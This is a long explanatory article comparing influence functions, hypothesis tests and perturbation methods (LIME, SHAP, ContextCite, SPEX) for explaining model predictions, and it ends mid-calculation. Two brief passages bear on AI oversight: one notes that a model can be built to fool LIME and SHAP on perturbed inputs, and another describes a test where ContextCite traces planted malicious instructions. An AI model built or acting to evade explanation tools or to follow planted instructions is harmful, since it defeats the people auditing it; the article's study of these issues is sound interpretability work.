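# Explaining black-box predictions with influence functions and hypothesis tests, compared with perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP

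## Three ways to explain a single prediction

A machine-learning model is a black box when nobody can understand its predictions by reading its parameters, the numbers set during training. People use such models to help make decisions about patients, loans and cancer treatments, and those affected may want to know why a model made a particular prediction. Researchers have developed several families of methods that give different kinds of explanation.

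Perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP alter parts of the input, measure how the output changes, and give each part a score. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight in training, so the explanation is a set of training examples. Hypothesis tests replace parts of the input with random substitutes and list the parts that have a statistically significant effect on the output, while limiting the expected share of false findings in the list.

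*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups methods by whether they score features of the input, examples in the training data, or internal components such as neurons. In this scheme, perturbation methods and hypothesis tests are both forms of input attribution, while influence functions are a form of training-data attribution. Methods in different groups often use the same basic technique. For example, removing a training example and retraining the model is the counterpart of greying out a patch of an image and rerunning the model.

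### One patient, three answers

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) examines a model with a known fault. The task was to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, using about 20,000 patient records from more than 100 US hospitals. Each record had 127 features, such as age, length of stay and test results. The data contained 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so 3 of the remaining 4 were readmitted cases. A model trained on the remaining data made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set.

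Suppose a doctor asks why the model gave one of these children a high risk. A perturbation method might attribute an increase of 25 percentage points in the predicted risk to the "under ten" feature and 4 to the length of stay, with a figure for each of the other 125 features (the figures here are invented). A hypothesis test might select four features, at a setting where on average at most 20% of the selected features are false findings.

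Influence functions explain a prediction by identifying the real training examples that most affected it. Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had been readmitted to hospital pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. A further calculation on those four records showed that the "under ten" feature accounted for much of their influence.

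The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, so its weights could be inspected directly. Inspecting them did not reveal the fault, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. The demonstration is neat, but Koh and Liang planted the fault themselves and knew which records should come up.

### Loss, gradients and training

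To see how a training patient can "push" a prediction, one needs to know what training does. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is for one example. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient returned to hospital and the model had put the chance at 80%, the loss is 0.22; had it said 30%, the loss would be 1.20. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

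$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $z_i$ for the $i$-th training example with its correct answer, $n$ for the number of examples and $L$ for the loss.

The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training usually moves the parameters in small steps against the gradient. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero because the gradients of individual examples cancel. Raising a given weight would reduce the loss on some examples, and lowering it would reduce the loss on others. If one patient is removed from the training data, the remaining gradients no longer cancel at that point, so training arrives at different parameters and the predictions for other patients change.

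A slide in the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 22* (2024) shows an image classifier that labels a picture "dog" with 82% confidence, and with 79% after one training image is removed and the model is retrained. Measuring the effect of removing each patient in turn from the hospital data this way, called leave-one-out retraining, would take 20,000 extra training runs. Influence functions estimate the same change from the gradients and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters.

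### Why testing many features produces false findings

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the test can reject. Here the claim is that a feature did not matter to the prediction, and the test needs a precise definition of "matter". The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) warns against common misreadings of p-values, which also affect explanations based on hypothesis tests. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the feature is irrelevant. It also does not measure the size of the feature's effect, because a tiny effect can produce a small p-value when the measurement is precise enough. So the features that pass a test do not necessarily have the largest effects.

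Testing many features creates a bigger problem. Suppose that none of the 127 hospital features mattered to a prediction, and each was tested at the usual threshold of 0.05. On average, about six would appear significant by chance, and the doctor would get a list of features that looked like an explanation. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would exceed 99%.

In a famous 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that apparently responded to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with the language model BERT. The experiment fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights,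 which had therefore learned nothing, and correlated summaries of the model's internal activity with whether each review was positive. Without correction, some of the correlations were statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

A standard correction should remove those, but it does not solve every problem. A simple classifier given the same random activity as input also predicted sentiment with some success. Such an effect may be large relative to chance but no larger than an untrained network of the same design would show. The paper proposes using the randomised network as the null hypothesis.

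*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) describes the harm a false finding could do. An oncologist uses a model that recommends a treatment from tumour data and receives a list of genes as the explanation. Gene measurements correlate strongly with one another, so a method that doesn't account for this may list many genes that the model doesn't use. The oncologist might then distrust a sound recommendation, or wrongly believe that the model has identified genes that drive the cancer.

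Burns and colleagues control the false discovery rate (FDR), which Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. If a procedure reports $R$ findings and $V$ of them are false, the FDR is the expected value of $V/R$, with the ratio set to zero when there are no findings. Benjamini and Hochberg's rule sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $i \cdot q/m$, where $q$ is the target rate. It then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and keeps that finding and all those before it. For independent tests, the rule provably holds the FDR to $q$ or less.

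Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their rule with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, which made 15 comparisons of patient outcomes. Nine of the 15 p-values are below 0.05. The older Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of making even one false finding, divides 0.05 by 15 and keeps only three, excluding lower mortality (p = 0.0095). The Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a 5% target keeps four, the fourth being lower mortality. At a 20% target, it keeps all nine.

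An FDR of 20% limits the expected share of reported features that are irrelevant, whereas a p-value threshold limits how often irrelevant features pass the test. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* describes this distinction as important for anyone correcting for multiple tests. An FDR of 20% is therefore different from a p-value threshold of 0.20, and it can be stricter than a threshold of 0.05. Suppose 10 of the 127 hospital features matter and a test at 0.05 catches half of them. The test would report those five features along with about six of the 117 irrelevant ones, so more than half of the list would be wrong.

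The FDR is also an average over many uses of the procedure, so a single list can have a much higher share of false findings. If no feature matters, every finding is false, and a 20% target still allows the procedure to report findings in one run out of five.

Power is the share of truly important features that a method finds. It has to be reported with the FDR, because a method that reports no features has an FDR of zero. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, every correction they compared lost power as the number of tests grew, which is a reason to test a few dozen regions of an image rather than every pixel.

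### What each approach needs

| Approach | What it needs | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation methods (LIME, SHAP) | Queries only: the model's outputs for altered inputs | A score for each input feature, positive or negative |
| Influence functions | The model's gradients and second derivatives, and its training data | A score for each training example, positive or negative |
| Hypothesis tests | Queries, plus a replacement distribution | A list of input features, with a target false discovery rate |

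A test draws substitute values for a feature from the replacement distribution. Burns and colleagues want the substitutes to yield plausible inputs, because a model can behave strangely on inputs unlike anything in its training data. "Queries only" slightly understates what LIME and SHAP need, since they also have to replace whatever they remove. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes explicit that most attribution scores are relative to a chosen reference distribution. A hypothesis test must specify that distribution, because its null hypothesis refers to it.

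The middle row conflicts with how people often talk about influence functions because "black box" has two meanings in this literature. Koh and Liang use it for a model whose predictions are hard to explain, and influence functions do explain the predictions of such models. The other meaning is black-box access, where a person can only send inputs and read outputs. Influence functions do not work with black-box access because computing an influence score requires the model's parameters and training data. A customer who can only reach a model through a paid interface can therefore run LIME on it but cannot compute influence scores.

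*ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who cannot query the model. It estimates feature scores from only a dataset and the model's recorded predictions. Because these users cannot check what the model would predict for a different input, the scores can reflect only the patterns in the data.

### What the model relies on, and what is true of the world

An explanation can be accurate about a model and still mislead anyone who takes it as medical knowledge. The hospital model relied on being under ten as a sign of danger, but there is almost no evidence that being under ten puts patients at higher risk. In the full data, 3 of the 24 children returned to hospital, compared with 3 of the 4 left after the deletion.

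Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that the two questions can require different calculations. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from survey records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed SHAP-style scores in two ways. The first method chose substitutes for missing features without regard to the values of the known ones, and BMI scored zero, as one would hope for a feature the model doesn't use. The second chose substitutes that respected the correlations in the data, which gave BMI a nonzero score because it carries information about waist circumference.

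Chen and colleagues do not call either answer wrong. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model uses. On data from a lending site, they changed applicants' features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest score, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster under the scores that ignore correlations. This had to happen for a linear model, because those scores are defined as the change in the prediction from setting a feature to its average, so the experiment illustrates the point more than it tests it.

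A biologist searching for genes wants to understand the disease much more than the model. To study this case, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the others. The scores that spread credit across correlated genes recovered more of the 40. Even these scores measure association, and interpreting them causally requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state those assumptions, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

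Saying that a feature pushed the model's score up does not necessarily mean that a higher value would push it further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this inference does not hold in general for a broad class of methods, and that an attribution of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

Hypothesis tests can also address either the world or the model. A standard statistical test checks whether a feature helps to predict the true outcome once all the other features are known, which is a question about the world. Burns and colleagues explain that replacing the true outcome with the model's output does not work, because a neural network computes its output from all of its inputs. Almost any change to a feature changes the output at least slightly, so every feature would count as important. A useful test of the model has to check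 whether the effect is surprisingly large compared with what substitute values would produce.

Influence functions address how a particular dataset produced a particular model, and a high score does not mean that a training record is wrong. The four children in the hospital data were real patients with correct records. The problem was that the other 20 were missing from the data, and influence functions could not identify them because they score only the examples in the training data.

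## What LIME and SHAP measure, and proofs of their limits

LIME and SHAP both run the model on many altered copies of an input, but they weight the copies differently, so they can give different scores for the same prediction.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then takes four steps.

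1. Make a large number of altered copies, for example 5,000. For each copy, choose at random how many parts to keep and which ones. A removed word disappears from the text, and a removed patch turns grey.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance between the original $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how slowly the weight falls with distance.
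4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which parts are present, with closer copies counting for more. At most $K$ parts may have a nonzero coefficient. The lasso, a kind of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, picks those parts, and a least-squares fit then sets their coefficients.

LIME presents the coefficients of its local linear model as the explanation of a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts presumably had the same pattern, so the problem didn't show up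 in the accuracy figure.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of LIME. It cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" by removing patches, because the colour is in every patch. And if the model's output is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well, but a user can detect poor fit by checking how well the linear model predicts the outputs for the altered copies.

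### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP takes its weights from game theory. A Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. For a prediction, the features are the players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

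Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If A is added first, the output stays at 0, so A contributes 0. If A is added second, the output rises from 0 to 1, so A contributes 1. A's average contribution over the two orderings is 0.5, and by symmetry so is B's.

LIME's coefficients for this model depend on the closeness weights. Suppose the linear fit includes a constant, and the weights are 1 for the full input, $a$ for a copy with one feature missing and $a^2$ for a copy with both missing. Each coefficient is then $1/(1+a)$, which is 0.5 when the weights are equal ($a = 1$) and approaches 1 as $a$ approaches 0. Coefficients near 1 match the drop in output from 1 to 0 when either feature is removed on its own, while coefficients of 0.5 split the credit for the output between the two features.

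Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They looked at explanations that add up one score per feature, a class that includes LIME, and showed that only Shapley values have three properties:

- The scores, added to a base value, equal the model's output.
- Features missing from the input score zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

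LIME's hand-picked weights break the first or the third of these, or both.

Computing the formula exactly takes a model run for every subset of features, and the 127 features of the hospital model have about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses a sample of subsets. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but gives a copy that keeps $s$ of $M$ features the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

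With ten features, a copy that keeps either nine of them or only one has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. A regression over all subsets with these weights returns the Shapley values exactly. LIME, by contrast, would give very little weight to the copy with a single feature, because it is so far from the original.

The uniqueness proof is a good reason to use Shapley values if a user wants the three properties, but some users may want something else. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the formula gives each symptom a score of +1. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit in this case, and report that SHAP agreed with their answers much better than rival methods did. That supports SHAP as a way of dividing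 credit, but the +1 has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of curing one symptom, which would raise the patient's score from 2 to 5.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

Most models cannot run on an input with missing values, so $v(S)$ needs substitute values for the features outside $S$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output given the known values, which means drawing substitutes that fit those values. To make the calculation practical, they assume that features are independent and draw substitutes without regard to the known values.

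This choice of replacement distribution can change every score, even when the model and the input stay the same. In the two-feature example, "absent" meant a fixed value of 0, and each feature scored 0.5. Suppose instead that each feature is present in half of the training data and the substitutes are drawn from that data. If they are drawn without regard to the known feature, the output averages 0.25 with nothing known and 0.5 with one feature known, so each feature scores 0.375. If the two features always occur together in the data and the substitutes are drawn to match the known feature, knowing one feature reveals the other, and each scores 0.25.

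Substitute values chosen without regard to the known ones can also create impossible inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model has learned nothing about such cases, so its output depends on how it extrapolates. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) used simple examples to show that this can produce misleading importance scores, and identified extrapolation by flexible models as a significant source of the error. Both papers are mainly about shuffling a column of data to measure a feature's importance, but the 2026 paper lists SHAP among the affected methods. The 2019 paper exempts explanations of single predictions, which seems hard to justify for LIME because it explains single predictions using photographs full of grey patches.

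Realistic substitutes take more work to generate, because someone has to model how each feature depends on the others. The 2026 paper does this by mapping the data to a normal distribution and back, and proves that the new points follow the original distribution if the dependence between features takes the form of a Gaussian copula. Realistic substitutes can also give credit to features that the model never uses, as Chen and colleagues found with body mass index.

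LIME and Kernel SHAP also have sampling noise because they draw altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations involve sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. When Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times at each sample size on two small decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than an older sampling method for similar accuracy. More samples reduce this noise but don't fix a poor replacement distribution. Researchers have also shown that a developer can build a model that relies on one feature for real inputs and another for altered ones, so that LIME and SHAP report the wrong feature.

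### The impossibility theorem

A positive score for income does not guarantee that a higher income would help a rejected applicant. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove that, for a large class of methods and models, using the score to predict the effect of such a change can fail to beat guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over a baseline distribution, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline input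 to the one being explained.

Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, for example whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly from its current value. The user sees the feature's score and can apply any decision rule to it. Specificity is the chance that the rule accepts the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it detects the second, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that

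$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignored the score and flipped a coin would do equally well.

The proof uses the fact that completeness ties the score to the model's average output over the baseline. For example, suppose a model has a single feature whose current value is 0.5, and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the model outputs $x$, its average output is 0, so the score is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A second model could output $-x$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and be low enough elsewhere for its average output to be −1. Its score would also be 0.5, since −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, even though its output falls near the input while the first model's rises. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a model exists for any local behaviour and any score.

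This only works if the class of models contains functions made of straight pieces that follow any chosen behaviour near the input and bend freely elsewhere. Linear models do not meet this condition, but neural networks of reasonable size do when built from ReLU units, a standard component made of two straight pieces. The baseline must also include values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, as training data nearly always does.

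Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether the failures in their worst-case theorem arise in typical cases. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score does not match the true direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For each network they took 20 inputs, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as random guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

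A later experiment found a similar weakness in the direction of SHAP scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a language model's internal activity, altered each feature directly, and compared the effects with the scores. For a linear classifier that read these features, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effect and −0.054 with its direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. This may be partly because the SHAP score for a linear model with independent features is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever it is below average.

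Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to define the question precisely and answer it by querying the model. To find out whether a small change to a feature matters, they try many small changes and check whether the output moves. This never produces a false positive, because it reports an effect only after observing one. If there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change, each query also reduces the chance of missing an effect. By their formula, five queries would detect a 1% change in output from a change of up to 5% in one feature over 90% of the time. Ten pixels that can all change together would require about 20,000 queries, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. They accept that this method is inefficient, and value it mainly because it comes with a guarantee that SHAP lacks.

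Despite the theorem, a Shapley value is still a correct division of the gap between this prediction and the average one, if that is what a user wants to know. The theorem also does not cover LIME, or rule out that someone with extra knowledge about the model could interpret the scores correctly. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends Shapley values for language models that read financial text, on the grounds that they satisfy a set of axioms about fairness and conceptual soundness. But completeness and linearity are also reasonable-sounding axioms, and satisfying them was not enough to make the scores informative about local behaviour.

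### Perturbation methods for language models

Someone who gives a language model several documents and gets a surprising answer may want to know which sentences produced it. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it applies only to features that can take more than a few values, and each sentence is either in the prompt or not.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues adapted the LIME recipe to this problem in *ContextCite* (2024). They delete a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and compute the probability of the model's original answer given the shortened prompt. After repeating this 32 to 256 times, they fit a lasso to the log-odds of the answer, and each sentence's coefficient is its score. Unlike LIME, they don't weight samples by closeness to the original. In one example they scored 98 sentences from 32 model calls, which is feasible because usually only a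 handful of sentences matter to a given statement.

The ContextCite paper evaluates its method with two measures. The first is how much the answer's probability drops when the top one, three or five sentences are deleted. The second, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over random deletions. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 calls matched or beat scores based on gradients, text similarity and attention weights. Attention came close on one model and did badly on the other. The paper also tests ContextCite on documents with planted malicious instructions, where the correct source is known. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

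*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of deleting one source at a time. It gives up some accuracy for speed by using shortcuts such as running a smaller model in place of the large one. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to longer inputs, namely conversations with AI agents (median length 77 sentences). It used 64 calls, while attention-based scores needed one. With fewer measurements than unknowns, the lasso returns a short list of sentences by construction.

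A single score per sentence or word also misses combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. SPEX scores groups of words as well, but a 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX relies on nearly all of them having no effect. It replaces words with a mask symbol in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal, and decodes the few important groups from the model's outputs. The number of model calls grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but a 100-word text already needs roughly 20,000.

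*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of model calls by a factor of about ten. It uses the fact that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, over 80% of the next-smaller subgroups of important groups were also important. Boosted decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the important groups from the trees. Its experiments used between about 1,300 and 5,300 calls for an input of 100 parts. At those budgets the older SPEX often did worse than a plain lasso, so modelling combinations helps only with enough data.

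Both methods fail if many combinations matter at once. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) provides some evidence that few do, since the top 3% or 5% of combinations were enough to closely reproduce a language model's outputs on every possible masking of an input. However, checking every masking is only possible for short inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that few combinations matter, but notes that finding them still takes exponential computation in the worst case.

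The main measure for SPEX and ProxySPEX is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts when random parts of the input are masked. SPEX improved on single-part scores by up to 20%, and ProxySPEX by about 15% to 25%. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP's $R^2$ is below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because Shapley values are not designed to predict randomly masked outputs. In the earlier two-feature example, their $R^2$ is one third, while that of the best linear fit is two thirds.

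$R^2$ is also measured on texts with about half their words missing, which few people would send, so even a high value leaves the problem of unrealistic inputs. Kang and colleagues also checked their results against sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question, and SPEX recovered more of them than competing methods did. But a sentence can support an answer without having caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this distinction, noting that a model may answer from what it learned in training or misread a sentence that says something else. In either case, the marked sentences would not be the right explanation.

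## How influence functions trace a prediction to training examples

Influence functions are a way to search the training data for the source of a model's prediction, using the trained model and without training another one. If a language model answers from what it learned in training, deleting sentences from the prompt will not reveal that source.

### From the jackknife to machine learning

Statisticians use the jackknife to judge how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. They leave out one observation, recompute the estimate from the rest, and repeat this for every observation. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memo, noted that leaving out an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. He proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the difference shrinks. The result is a derivative, which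 statisticians can calculate without recomputing the estimate.

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studied essentially the same derivative for a different purpose, to understand how badly a few outliers can distort an estimate. The influence curve describes how far an estimate moves when a little extra data is added at a given value. The mean's curve rises without limit, so a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount, whereas the median's curve levels off.

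The next application was regression, where Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, introduced a measure of how much each data point contributes to the fitted coefficients. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the odd features of a few cases more than the overall relationships in the data. Their datasets were small by current standards, with 24 observations and 10 parameters in one case. Cook (1986) questioned whether Hampel's curve was the right foundation for this work, writing that it "may be more of a hindrance than a help" and noting that it relies on a function of the true distribution behind the data.

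Koh and Liang brought the technique to modern machine learning in 2017. They applied the basic formula from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) to the loss on individual test examples and showed how to compute it for models with many parameters. The older statistical use continues in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), which uses a linear approximation in the weights to replace the repeated refits needed to estimate a model's error or variability.

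### Deriving the formula

Start from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, which minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)$, and pick a training example $z$. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the parameters settle at the new minimum:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ entirely. The gradient at the new minimum must be zero, which gives the first-order optimality condition:

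$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)$$

For most models nobody can solve this equation exactly. But if $\epsilon$ is small, the new parameters are close to the old ones, and a straight-line approximation to each gradient should be accurate. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in the parameters and $H$ for the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$:

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \bigl[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\bigr]\Delta$$

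The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum. The term $\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta$ is a product of two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Jaeckel's memo contains the version for a single parameter, in which the inverse Hessian is simply division by the average second derivative.

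The chain rule then converts a change in parameters into a change in the loss on a test example. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the rate at which the test loss changes as $z$ gains weight, so helpful training examples have negative values. Multiplying it by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removing $z$. A positive result means the model would do worse on the test example without $z$.

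Influence functions can also be applied to quantities other than the test loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the formula for any measurable quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the score a model gives to a particular answer. They also consider adding an example instead of removing one. The formula then gives the same number with the opposite sign, because it treats the effect as linear.

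### What each factor does

The logistic regression in Koh and Liang's experiments shows the factors separately. Let each label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $x$ be the vector of features, and let $\sigma$ be the function that turns the model's score into a probability. The influence is then

$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\hat\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x) \cdot x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$$

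The factor $\sigma(-y\hat\theta^\top x)$ comes from the training gradient and is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training example. If the model assigns a patient's true outcome a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01. If it assigns 30%, the factor is 0.7, which is 70 times as large. So outliers and badly fitted examples tend to have the most influence. The matching factor for the test example is the same for every training example, so it rescales all the scores without changing their order.

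The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. When many examples vary along some direction, moving the parameters that way quickly raises the loss on them, so the parameters move little. They move more easily along directions in which few examples vary. The same gradient moves the parameters 100 times as far in a direction with a curvature of 0.01 as in one with a curvature of 1. In the hospital data, changing the "under ten" weight would have raised the loss on hardly any records apart from the four children's, which probably helps explain why those four were so influential.

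The test gradient determines which parameter changes matter to the prediction. For example, a training patient can greatly change a feature's weight without affecting the prediction for a test patient whose value for that feature is zero.

A simpler way to find relevant training examples is to look for those most similar to the test input. The usual measure is the product $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$, which is largest for the nearest neighbours when all inputs have the same length. It ignores how well the model fits the training example and how strongly the other examples constrain the model's parameters. Koh and Liang tested the difference on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training image with the test image's label counts as helpful and every other image as harmful. With it, many 7s were harmful to the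 prediction for a test 7. One was so different from the test image under the model that including it in the training data made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. Because this comparison takes the full formula as its standard, it shows only that the missing factors change the answer, and retraining is needed to show that they improve it.

How closely influence follows similarity also depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to separate dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine that compares images by the distance between their pixels. For that model, influence fell as pixel distance grew, and nearby fish mostly helped it recognise a test fish while nearby dogs mostly hurt. The other was Inception v3, an image network, with only its last layer retrained. Its influence scores were much less related to pixel distance,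 and some of the most helpful training images for recognising the fish were of dogs. Both models classified the test image correctly, so their predictions would not have revealed this difference.

### The mean of four numbers

A model with one parameter lets us check the formula by hand. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss for a number $x$ is half the squared error, $(x-\theta)^2/2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 4$. The gradient for $x$ is $\theta - x$, which at $\hat\theta$ is $-6$ for $x = 10$. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so $H = 1$.

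By the formula, the mean changes by $-1 \times (-6) = 6$ per unit of extra weight on the 10. Removing the 10 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the predicted change is $-1.5$. The mean of the other three numbers is 2, down from 4, so the actual change is $-2$.

Now take a test point at 5. Its loss at $\hat\theta = 4$ is 0.5 and its gradient is $-1$. The predicted change in its loss is $-1 \times (-1.5)$, a rise of 1.5. The true loss at the new mean of 2 is 4.5, a rise of 4. The same calculation for each of the four numbers gives:

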